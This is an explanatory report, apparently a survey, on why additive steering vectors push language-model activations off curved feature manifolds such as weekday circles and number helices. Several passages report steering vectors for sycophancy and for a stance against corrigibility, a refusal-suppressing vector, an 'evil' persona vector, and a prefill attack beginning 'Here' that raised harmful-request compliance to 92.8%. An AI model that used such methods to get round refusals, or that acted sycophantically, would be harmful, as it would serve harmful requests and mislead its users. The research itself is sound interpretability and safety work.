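# Why adding a steering vector moves activations off curved feature manifolds

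## Steering vectors, activations and features that lie on curves

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. In the most common form, a researcher computes one steering vector in advance and adds it to the activations. The method assumes that a concept such as positive sentiment corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that adding the same vector works from any starting point. Some concepts do not fit this assumption. Language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, and moving in a straight line from a point on a circle generally ends somewhere off the circle. Strong steering also tends to produce broken text, but how much of that comes from curvature is harder to determine than the geometry suggests.

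### Activations and normalisation

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers, 1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model on which some of the first steering experiments ran. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the vector after layer l. The term a_l comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m_l comes from a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The model uses its final state to compute a probability for every possible next token. This report uses "activation" to mean the residual stream vector for one token at one layer. Each activation is a point in a space with 1,600 or more dimensions.

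A normalisation step rescales each activation before a layer uses it. Llama and many other recent models use the version that Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies the result by a learned constant. For example, the root mean square of (3, 4) is √12.5, about 3.54, so the division gives (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same result. The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean of the entries, but its output doesn't depend on the input's overall scale either. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of either version always lies on an ellipsoid, whatever the input's magnitude.

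This matters for steering because the next layer's input doesn't depend on the activation's overall length, or norm. Adding a steering vector that only lengthens the activation therefore doesn't change that input, although the longer activation stays in the residual stream and later layers' additions are smaller relative to it. If the steering vector points in a new direction, its effect depends on its size relative to the activation. Once it is far larger than the activation, it determines almost all of the layer's input.

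### Adding a vector

Additive steering replaces an activation x with

x + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, sets the size and sign of the push. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a very simple way to get v. Earlier work had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. Turner's team ran the model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one from the other. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

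A single pair of prompts leaves a lot of noise in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. Averaging the differences over all pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one class average from the other:

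v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

This "difference of means" is now a standard method. In one example, the researchers built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, at every token position after the user's prompt. When the user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model with α = 2 called this a great idea. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, fat and calories.

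The effects varied by behavior. On multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter model, moving α from −1 to 0 to +1 raised the average probability of a "corrigible" answer, one that accepts correction by humans, from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the corresponding probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not make sycophantic answers more likely than they were without steering. Panickssery and colleagues also noticed that larger values of α made free-form answers worse, so they kept it small.

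The added vector αv is the same for every activation x, whether x already shows the behaviour strongly, shows its opposite, or has nothing to do with it.

That makes sense if concepts are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the popular wording of this idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which held that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The intuition is older and comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak one, that some are. It also describes a version by Park and colleagues, in which adding a steering vector can change a concept. Park's theoretical analysis covers only the last layer of a model, whereas steering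 usually works best around the middle. The case for additive steering in the middle layers therefore rests mostly on experiments in which it often worked.

### Features on circles and helices

Calendar features are good counterexamples to the strong version. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A feature that is a direction needs only one dictionary vector, but a circle needs many that point in similar directions, so they grouped similar vectors and looked at the activations each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, three groups showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. All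 three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a score for how hard a group is to split into simpler parts. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

The circles appear most clearly on the second and third principal components, the directions along which the points vary second and third most. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is present, which corresponds to the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone.

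A circle in a plot of a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but correctly answers only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", against 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B. To test whether the two stronger models use the circle, the team moved the activation's position on it from one day to another, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and checked which answer the model then favoured. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one for the new day, which is strong evidence that the models compute with the circle.

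Engels and colleagues clarify that the circle lies in a flat plane and is in that sense still "linear", but one dimension is not enough to represent it. A steering vector can lie entirely within the right plane and still move an activation off the circle.

Activations for numbers have a more complicated shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as a fixed matrix applied to nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this combination a generalised helix. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one position on the period-10 circle, but the linear part separates them. For whole numbers, the period-2 circle reduces to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd numbers.

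To test the fit, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score recovered. The true activation recovered 8.34 points, the helix 7.21, and the same number of principal components 6.13, so the helix captures most of what the model uses for addition. The helix recovered less than the principal components on integer division by 5 (4.55 points against 5.24) and multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65). The activations for numbers apparently contain structure that the helix misses.

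Many such features lie on curves, but not all do. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared candidate shapes for several kinds of time expression in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Calendar dates fitted a circle, while other expressions fitted lines or clusters, though rival shapes often had similar scores. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, gives colour as an example of a feature that needs a surface. The curve or surface on which activations lie as one feature varies is called a feature manifold.

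### Fitting the curve

To recover a feature manifold, a researcher usually collects activations from many prompts, projects them onto a few principal components, averages those that share a value such as "Wednesday", and draws a smooth curve through the averages, called centroids. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B with cubic splines, which are smooth curves built from joined cubic pieces. They closed the curve into a loop for weekdays and months and left it open for letters and ages. The spline passes exactly through every centroid, and manifold steering moves activations along it. To recover the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark instead projected the activations onto 100 principal components and fitted the nine quantities by regression, without averaging.

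Seven centroids determine a weekday curve, and every other point on it is interpolated. Engels and colleagues thought the points between days might be meaningful, because phrases like "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubts that interpretation. Although the circle orders the days well, there is little sign that the points between them represent hours. Explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation along the curve, up to halfway to the next day, changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the curve changed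 it by one to two hours.

### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Papers on steering often warn that a steered activation is "off-manifold", and they do not all mean the same thing.

Sometimes "off-manifold" means that no prompt produces the activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) starts from the fact that all possible prompts can be listed, so they produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. A steered activation almost surely misses all of these points, even when the steering vector is tiny, so being off-manifold in this sense has little to do with the vector's size.

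Others say an activation is off the manifold when it lies in a region where natural activations seldom fall. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on which texts one samples and how one measures distance.

The third possibility is that the activation is off the curve of the feature being steered, whatever the rest of the vector looks like. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *The Shape of Beliefs*, where they discuss steering between two class averages on a curved set. Their model predicts numbers drawn from a bell curve. Moving the activation in a straight line from the average for a mean of 300 towards the average for a mean of 700 may take it out of the set of activations that encode bell curves of the same width.

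On the weekday circle, the point halfway along the fitted curve between Tuesday and Wednesday is on the feature's curve by construction. It is almost certainly unreachable, since a prompt would land exactly there only by coincidence. Whether it is rare depends on whether the effect of the preceding text is removed. Gupta and colleagues took nearly 33,000 snippets of web text ending in a weekday and projected the activations onto the circle's plane. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the clouds overlapped. Most of that scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. With the shift removed, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. The halfway point, about 0.45 from either day, then lies in the thinly populated gap between two of them.

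*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports a similar case, in which both the straight path and a spline through the class averages left the cloud of activations from real prompts. Conversely, an activation can be inside the cloud but far from the fitted curve. The activation for an ordinary "Tuesday" on a web page is common, and it is reachable because a prompt produced it, but its context may well have moved it half a radius or more away from the curve.

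## What adding a fixed vector does to a point on a circle or a helix

Papers on steering usually describe in words how a steered activation can leave the feature's curve. *PolyGandr* (2026), which treats the steering of generative models as movement through a space, notes that a straight line can leave a curved manifold and that a direction with a clear meaning in one place may not keep that meaning elsewhere. For a circle, school trigonometry is enough to calculate both effects exactly.

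The calculation assumes that the values are evenly spaced around a perfect circle of radius r, that each activation starts exactly at the centroid for its value, and that the steering vector lies in the circle's plane. It also assumes that the model determines the value from the angle, so an activation anywhere in the plane counts as the nearest value. Real weekday circles meet these conditions only roughly, and some of the results below are sensitive to the deviations.

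### The in-plane radius after a push

Measure all positions from the centre of the circle, and let x be the activation's position in the plane, so that x has length r. Let the steering vector v have length 1, which makes the coefficient α the length of the push. If ψ is the angle between x and v, the law of cosines gives the new squared distance from the centre:

|x + αv|² = r² + 2αr cos ψ + α²

The steered point is on the circle only if its squared distance from the center equals r², which means α(α + 2r cos ψ) = 0, so α = 0 or α = −2r cos ψ. The first solution leaves x where it is, and the second moves it to the other point where the line through x in the direction v meets the circle. Any other push moves x off the circle. If v is at right angles to x, the line is tangent to the circle at x, so every nonzero push moves x off the circle.

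The push length that returns an activation to the circle depends on ψ, which depends on where the activation starts. Adding αv to every point on the circle produces a second circle of the same size, with its centre a distance α away. The two circles cross at two points at most, so at most two starting points land back on the original circle. Of those two, one moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, by equal angles. A single vector can therefore move only one starting point one place along in the intended direction and keep it on the circle. If the push is longer than the diameter, the circles don't meet, so no starting point lands back on the original circle.

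Moving every point along the circle takes a rotation. The step from each weekday to the next always has the same length, but its direction changes with the day, so seven days need seven different vectors. These vectors average to zero because each day is added once as a destination and subtracted once as a starting point. The same is true for a closed loop of any shape. Averaging therefore can't produce a steering vector for "one day later", although it removes noise from a steering vector for a behaviour.

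One way to avoid leaving the curve is to choose the vector to suit the starting point. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. To change the represented count, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. They edited three early layers at the last two tokens of a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. Changing only six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The edit is still an addition, but the added vector is different for every pair of counts, and computing it requires knowing the current count, which ordinary additive steering does not require.

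### One vector applied to seven weekdays

Put Monday at 0° and the other days at steps of 51.4° (a seventh of a full turn). The vector from Monday to Tuesday has length 2r sin 25.7° = 0.87r and points at 115.7°. Adding it to each day in turn gives these results:

| Starting day | Intended day | Angle before | Angle after | Reads as | In-plane radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 0° | 51.4° | Tuesday | 1.00r |
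| Tuesday | Wednesday | 51.4° | 81.0° | Wednesday | 1.58r |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 102.9° | 108.8° | Wednesday | 1.86r |
| Thursday | Friday | 154.3° | 136.4° | Thursday | 1.76r |
| Friday | Saturday | 205.7° | 164.8° | Thursday | 1.32r |
| Saturday | Sunday | 257.1° | 197.9° | Friday | 0.63r |
| Sunday | Monday | 308.6° | 0° | Monday | 0.25r |

Of the seven days, only Monday lands on the circle when the vector is added, and it lands on Tuesday. Tuesday and Sunday also read as the next day, but they end up at the wrong distance from the center. Wednesday and Thursday still read as the same day, and Friday and Saturday read as the previous day. The only other starting point that lands on the circle is halfway between Friday and Saturday, and the vector moves it back to halfway between Thursday and Friday.

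The differences come from the angle between the vector and each starting day. Wednesday is only 12.9° from the vector's direction, so the push moves it almost straight outwards and hardly turns it. At Friday, the vector points backward along the tangent. Sunday lies almost opposite the vector's direction, so the push moves it inwards, nearly to the centre. It ends up pointing exactly at Monday, but a further disturbance of 0.11r could push it over the boundary to another day, compared with 0.43r for a point on the circle.

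The "reads as" column is only reliable if models take the day from the angle. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B. At layer 5, they placed the activation at 100 different angles and at distances from 0 to 2 times the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model gave in answer to the weekday questions. They concluded from the pattern of answers that the angle encodes the day. The largest radius in the table is 1.86r, so all seven results fall within the range they tested. However, as in their other test, they had averaged away everything outside the circle's plane, including any other information about the day.

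Uneven spacing could change some rows. The steered Tuesday reads as Wednesday by a margin of only 3.9°, and Gupta's team found that the gaps between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B range from 44° to 60°. With real centroids, it might well still read as Tuesday. The margins for Wednesday and Thursday are wider, at 19.7° and 7.9°. Friday and Saturday pass the boundary to the previous day by 15° or more, and Saturday remains about 18° short of reaching Thursday.

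The radius also varies from one activation to another, since it reflects how strongly the weekday feature is present. A fixed vector changes the angle of a weak activation more than that of a strong one, so the Monday-to-Tuesday vector can miss Tuesday even when it is added to a Monday. It carries a Monday at half the usual radius to 81.0°, which reads as Wednesday. A Monday at twice the usual radius gets only to 25.7°, the boundary between Monday and Tuesday.

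### When the radius grows and when it shrinks

Adding a steering vector can shrink the radius as well as increase it, contrary to the common claim that additive steering always makes activations longer. The change in squared radius is α(α + 2r cos ψ), which is negative when the vector points partly inwards and α lies between 0 and −2r cos ψ. In the weekday example, the radius grows for four days, shrinks for two and stays the same for Monday. The squared radius does grow on average. Over evenly spaced starting points the cosines cancel, so the average is r² + α², which is 1.75r² in this example.

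The most familiar case in which the radius shrinks is a straight line between two centroids. Experiments with known values often use such lines. The straight-line baseline in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, for instance, is

(1 − t) × (starting centroid) + t × (final centroid)

with t running from 0 to 1. This is the same as adding t times the difference between the centroids to the starting centroid. The path is a chord of the circle, so all of it except the two ends lies inside, and it comes closest to the centre halfway along. For days an angle θ apart, the radius at that point is r cos(θ/2):

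| Days apart | Example | Radius halfway | Share of the straight line that reads as an endpoint | Same share on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday to Tuesday | 0.90r | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Monday to Wednesday | 0.62r | 62% | 50% |
| 3 | Monday to Thursday | 0.22r | 71% | 33% |

The last two columns differ because equal steps along a chord don't turn the activation by equal angles. Near either end, the path from Monday to Thursday is far from the centre and points almost straight towards or away from it, so the angle changes slowly. Close to the centre, the angle changes quickly. As a result, Tuesday and Wednesday together take up only 29% of the line, though they cover two thirds of the arc. A straight path between two months can skip the months in between entirely. January and July are opposite each other on an ideal circle of twelve, so the line between them runs through the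 centre, and every point on it has the angle of January or July except the centre itself, where the angle is undefined. Some of the jumping that researchers have measured on straight paths would therefore occur even if the model read every angle perfectly.

The radius grows in three common situations. The first is a tangent step, where ψ = 90° and the new radius is √(r² + α²). The second is continuing along the chord past the second centroid, which takes the activation outside the circle. Doubling the Monday-to-Tuesday push, for example, leaves a Monday activation at 1.58r. The third is adding a vector from the wrong starting point, as with Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in the weekday table. Straight-line interpolation between the right pair of centroids involves none of these, but additive steering across many prompts will often involve the third. Experiments on one method therefore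 don't reliably predict the radius that the other produces, even when both start from the same two class averages.

### A larger coefficient does not travel further round

Adding larger multiples of the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to a Monday activation moves it through the week only as far as Wednesday. The activation starts to read as Tuesday at 0.5 times the vector and as Wednesday at 1.8 times, and it still reads as Wednesday at every larger coefficient.

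This happens because αv eventually becomes much larger than x, so the sum points in nearly the same direction as v. Here that direction is 115.7°, which is closer to Wednesday than to any other day. A negative coefficient moves the activation towards the opposite direction, 295.7°, which reads as Sunday. No value of α makes a Monday activation read as Thursday, Friday or Saturday. *Angular Steering* (2025) shows more generally that, for a fixed norm, adding a vector amounts to rotating the activation by less than 180° within the plane that contains both.

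Adding six times the Monday-to-Tuesday vector makes all seven starting days read as Wednesday, even though the vector was built to mean "one day later". The resulting points have in-plane radii between 4.2r and 6.2r, well beyond the range that Engels and colleagues tested, so it is an open question whether a real model would still give a weekday. If it did, the answer would no longer depend on the starting day.

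This is what a user needs if they always want the model to say "Wednesday". But it is a problem when the steering vector is supposed to represent a relation, such as "later" or "next", which has to give different answers for different starting values.

### Why the activation's norm hardly registers the change

Checking the length of the whole activation is usually a poor way to detect a departure from the circle. The in-plane radius can change a lot, but one feature's circle usually accounts for a small part of the total length. For example, if the activation has length 10r and the circle has radius r and is centred on zero within its plane, the plane contributes r² to the squared norm and the other dimensions contribute 99r².

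Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to a Wednesday activation raises the plane's contribution to the squared norm from r² to 3.45r². The norm rises from 10r to √(102.45)r, or 10.12r, an increase of about 1.2%, while the in-plane radius grows by 86%. Adding the same vector to a Sunday activation reduces the in-plane radius by 75% and the norm by 0.5%.

Norms vary far more than that across ordinary text. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured norms three quarters of the way through seven models, using ten collections of text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 8.0% of the mean at the last token of the prompt and 12.5% across generated tokens. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the figures were 52.7% and 21.1%. A rise of 1.2% is small compared with this variation, so the steered Wednesday would look normal to anyone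 who checked only its norm.

The percentages are somewhat different for circles that are not centred on zero, because the push may also lengthen or shorten the part of the activation that belongs to the centre. A push of 0.87r still can't change a norm of 10r by more than 8.7%, whatever its direction. The change in norm doesn't measure the activation's distance from the circle.

For the same reason, shrinking the steered activation back to its original norm would barely correct the radius. In the Wednesday example, the radius would fall only from 1.86r to 1.83r.

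A steering vector usually has a component outside the circle's plane, which may greatly lengthen the activation without moving it around the circle. Reporting an activation's norm is therefore not the same as reporting its in-plane radius.

### Helices and the representation of numbers

A helix adds a straight axis to the circle. Its points have the form

(r cos θ, r sin θ, bθ)

so that each full turn climbs by 2πb. Suppose that a shift has some part across the axis. Seen from above, it moves a circle to an overlapping or separate circle, so at most two angles in each turn can land back on the helix, and their heights have to match as well. A shift straight along the axis keeps every point at its old angle but changes its height. The new height fits the old angle only if the shift is a whole number of turns. Any other shift along the axis lands between the coils.

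Unlike a circle, an endless helix has a family of nonzero vectors that move every point on the curve to another point on the curve. These vectors run parallel to the axis, and their length is the distance the helix rises in a whole number of turns.

In the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, adding n to a number ought to turn each of the four circles by n divided by its period:

| Change in the number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
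|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | 50 turns | 20 turns | 10 turns | 1 turn |
| +10 | 5 turns | 2 turns | 1 turn | 0.1 turn |
| +1 | 0.5 turn | 0.2 turn | 0.1 turn | 0.01 turn |

Adding 100 to a number moves its point a whole number of turns around each of the four circles, so the point ends where it started on all of them. Only the linear part changes, so the same vector works for every starting number. Adding 10 returns the point to its starting position on three circles but moves it 36° around the fourth. Adding 1 changes its position on all four.

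The +100 vector is the only shift that fits the helix perfectly, but it has little practical use. The helix was fitted only to numbers below 100, and adding 100 to any of these gives a three-digit number, outside that range. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the number activations jumps at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark took as a sign that three-digit numbers lie in a different space.

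Subtracting the activation for 20 from the activation for 30 gives a steering vector for +10. Adding it to the activation for 70 gets most of the structure right. The linear part moves to 80, and the positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 correctly stay the same. On the period-100 circle, the vector is right for 20, which sits at 72°, but 70 sits on the opposite side, at 252°. Adding the vector there moves the point backwards, to the angle for about 63, and out to 1.33 times the circle's radius. The activation now combines a linear part for 80 with a period-100 part for about 63. This mismatch may be serious, because circles with longer periods tend to be larger in GPT-J. It is also hard to assess exactly, because one axis of the period-100 circle overlaps with the linear part, so the two don't vary independently.

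The period-2 circle is the simplest example of why adding a fixed vector for +1 fails. The vector from 4 to 5 goes from the circle's even point to its odd point. Adding it to 5, which is already at the odd point, pushes the activation out to three times its original distance from the centre instead of back to the even point. The same happens with every odd number, because moving from odd to even requires the opposite vector.

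Averaging over starting numbers has a different effect than averaging over weekdays. The average difference between the activations for consecutive numbers from 0 to 99 is the activation for 99 minus the activation for 0, divided by 99. Almost all of the periodic part cancels, and the linear part remains. Adding this averaged vector would increase a number's general size by one but leave its last digit and parity unchanged, so it might be good enough for getting larger numbers but not for getting the next number.

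There is some evidence that the curve between fitted numbers is real, not just a line drawn through points. Kantamneni and Tegmark left out all numbers ending in 3, fitted the period-100 part to the rest, and then projected the missing numbers into the fitted space. The missing numbers landed roughly where the curve predicts; 93, for instance, fell between 89 and 95. When the team shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect on the model's answers, so the shape isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

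Other counted quantities have less regular curves. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. In the first three dimensions it resembles a helix, and in the other three its twists are more complicated. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar shape in Llama-3.1-8B, where two components rotate as the count rises and a third increases almost steadily. A curve this irregular may have no shift that maps it onto itself, even a shift by a whole number of turns.

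The character count also shows that a direction that predicts a value well is not necessarily one along which the value can be changed. A single direction fitted to Claude's activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, even though the model does not store the count along a line. On a helix, a point's distance along the axis gives its position on the curve almost directly, but pushing the point along the axis by part of a turn doesn't change its angle, so the point ends up off the helix.

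Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count, and that the activation's length within the six dimensions gives the model's confidence. If weekdays work in a similar way, the radii in the weekday table imply that steering would turn Sunday into a very weak Monday and Wednesday into an unusually strong Wednesday. This fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that the radius reflects intensity, although neither team tested whether this holds for steered activations.

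### How the error grows with the length of the step

Most of the examples so far involve steps nearly as long as the circle's radius. Short steps do much better. After a tangent step of length s, the distance from the circle is

√(r² + s²) − r ≈ s²/(2r)

and halfway along a chord of length s it is

r − √(r² − s²/4) ≈ s²/(8r)

Both approximations hold when s is small compared with r. A circle's curvature κ is 1/r, so the two errors are about κs²/2 and κs²/8. The same estimates apply to other smooth curves, because a short piece of any smooth curve is close to an arc of a circle with radius 1/κ. For a regular helix, κ is r/(r² + b²), so stretching the helix along its axis lowers κ and both errors.

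The chord stays closer to the curve because both its ends lie on it. Its midpoint is s/2 from either end, so replacing s with s/2 in κs²/2 gives the midpoint's distance from the curve, κs²/8.

In both cases, halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. A tangent step of 0.1r misses the circle by 0.005r, which is negligible compared with the natural scatter of the weekday activations. For a tangent step as long as the chord between neighbouring days, 0.87r, the rule gives 0.38r and the exact value is 0.32r, which is how far the steered Friday was from the circle. For the chord itself, the rule gives 0.094r and the exact value is 0.099r. The rule is no longer accurate for the chord from Monday to Thursday, where it gives 0.48r and the exact value is 0.78r.

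Tests on artificial surfaces broadly agree with the rule. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight steering moved points further from the data when curvature was higher and, at a fixed curvature, when the steering was stronger.

Covering a long distance in many short steps, finding the new tangent each time, helps less than the rule for one step suggests. Every tangent step ends slightly outside the circle it started from, and the errors add up. Going from Monday to Thursday in ten tangent steps leaves the activation at a radius of 1.42r, and a hundred steps leave it at 1.04r. Ten times as many steps reduce the final error by a factor of about ten, not a hundred. A method that follows the curve closely therefore has to correct the radius as it goes, or move directly from one point on a fitted curve to another.

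## Can any prompt produce a steered activation?

Mishra and colleagues prove that prompts, however long or strange, almost never exactly reproduce a steered activation. This includes activations steered off the weekday circle. The proof applies to straight features as well as curved ones, so it is not evidence about curvature. It also doesn't show whether it is harmful to use activations that no prompt produces.

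### Countably many prompts in a continuous space

All possible prompts can be listed, so a layer's natural activations are countable. Suppose the steering vector is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve in every dimension. Adding it to an activation x gives another prompt's activation only if the vector exactly equals the difference between the two. The probability of drawing any one such difference is zero, and there are only countably many of them, so the probability that any prompt produces the steered activation is also zero.

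A difference-of-means vector is harder to handle because it isn't random. It comes from the same model as the activations, so adding it could give exactly the activation that some prompt produces. For example, adding Turner's "Love" minus "Hate" vector with α = 1 to the activation for "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love". The theorem rules out such cases by requiring at least two prompts on each side of the contrast, with varying lengths and no position at which all prompts on one side have the same token.

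For the remaining cases, the proof treats the model's weights as the random quantity. Take a starting prompt s and a candidate match s′, and define

g(Θ) = ‖F(s′; Θ) − (F(s; Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

where Θ stands for all the weights, F gives the activation and v is the steering vector. The candidate matches only if g(Θ) = 0. With the smooth activation functions that most recent models use, g is real-analytic in the weights, which means that it equals a convergent power series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as sin x is zero only at isolated points. It is therefore enough to find a single choice of weights for which g is not zero.

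Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand. For prompts of the same length that end in different tokens, they switch off all attention and feed-forward computation, so each activation is just the last token's embedding, and make the two embeddings perpendicular. For prompts of the same length that differ only earlier on, they set up one attention head to carry information forward from the first token that differs. For prompts of different lengths, they use the position embeddings. Each candidate prompt then rules out only a set of weights with zero volume, and countably many such sets together still have zero volume.

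Weights are random before training, and the argument relies on any set of weights with zero volume having zero probability. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that this remains true after training by gradient descent. The paper's main result, which is related to the one here, is that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts did.

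A third theorem covers vectors chosen to match another prompt's activation. We can always set v to the exact difference between two natural activations, as in the "Love" and "Hate" example. But steering usually adds the same vector at every token. Once both texts continue by a token, the difference between their activations changes, and adding the old vector almost surely no longer produces a match. Choosing a new vector for every token could preserve the match, but this would just copy in the other prompt's activations.

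Making α smaller doesn't help either. The points x + αv form a straight line, and each natural activation on that line corresponds to a single value of α. So at most countably many values of α can give a natural activation, in any model and for any nonzero vector v.

All of these arguments assume exact real numbers. Actual models store activations with limited precision, which the theorems do not cover. Only finitely many activations are then possible, and rounding removes the effect of a small enough steering vector.

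### Searching for a matching prompt

No experiment can check every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues tried several ways of finding one that produces a matching activation. They used chat versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 with roughly half a billion to a billion parameters. They tested two steering vectors on ten prompts each, one that suppresses refusals of harmful requests and one that gives the model an "evil" persona.

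The main tool was SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the target activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. On unsteered activations, it recovered the prompts in all three models, and the distance to the target was close to zero for the correct token, at least ten times smaller than for the runner-up. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model because no token produced an activation close to the target. The search is exhaustive at the first position, where the activation depends on only one token, but it does not cover prompts in which the same activation might occur at a later position.

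Taking the nearest token at each position anyway usually recovered the original prompt, even at high coefficients, though sometimes with small errors. The steered activation was far from every natural activation in the search, but the one from its own prompt was still the closest. When the model was run on the recovered prompt without steering, it behaved normally.

They also tried to match the refusal vector with in-context examples. They placed between 1 and 64 harmful questions, each with a compliant answer, before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing. If the examples worked the same way as steering, they should have brought the activations closer to the steered ones. Instead, the activations were closest in the baseline, which used the same question and steered answer with no examples and no steering. As examples were added, the distance grew in Llama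 and rose only slightly or stayed flat in the other two models.

This comparison is weaker than the SipIt test. The baseline differs from the steered run only by the steering, whereas 64 examples add pages of new text, and preceding text shifts activations whatever it is about. A control with 64 harmless examples would show how much of the extra distance comes from the added text alone. Still, none of the prompts tested, including those from an automatic optimiser, matched the steered activations. Even when Llama copied a steered answer word for word, as instructed, its activations differed from the steered ones.

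A prompt can produce the same behaviour without producing the same activation. Forcing the answer to begin with "Here" raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered from 3.8% to 92.8%, close to the 99.0% that steering achieved. A version of the model trained to resist attacks on its activations answered none of the requests when forced to begin with "Here", but answered 91.0% under steering. So steering sometimes produces a behaviour that a simple prompt attack doesn't, but the theorems do not predict when.

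### Unreachable does not mean far away

The theorems do not establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest natural one. The rational numbers are also countable, and almost every real number is irrational, yet every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Natural activations need not be packed that densely, and the SipIt results suggest large gaps between them at the first token. But the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, and Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a natural activation can come to a steered one.

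The theorems also don't distinguish curved features from flat ones. If a model stored a feature along a perfectly straight line, adding a vector along that line would keep the activation on the feature's manifold, but the result would still almost surely not match any natural activation.

The fact that no prompt can produce an activation also doesn't predict broken text. In the persona experiments, α = 2 produced garbage in Llama and Gemma, so the team used α = 1, which gave readable answers. The theorem applies equally to both settings, and a property shared by nearly all steered activations can't explain why some of them damage the output. The theorem supports calling these activations "off-manifold" only in the sense that no prompt produces them.

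### Harmless and harmful departures

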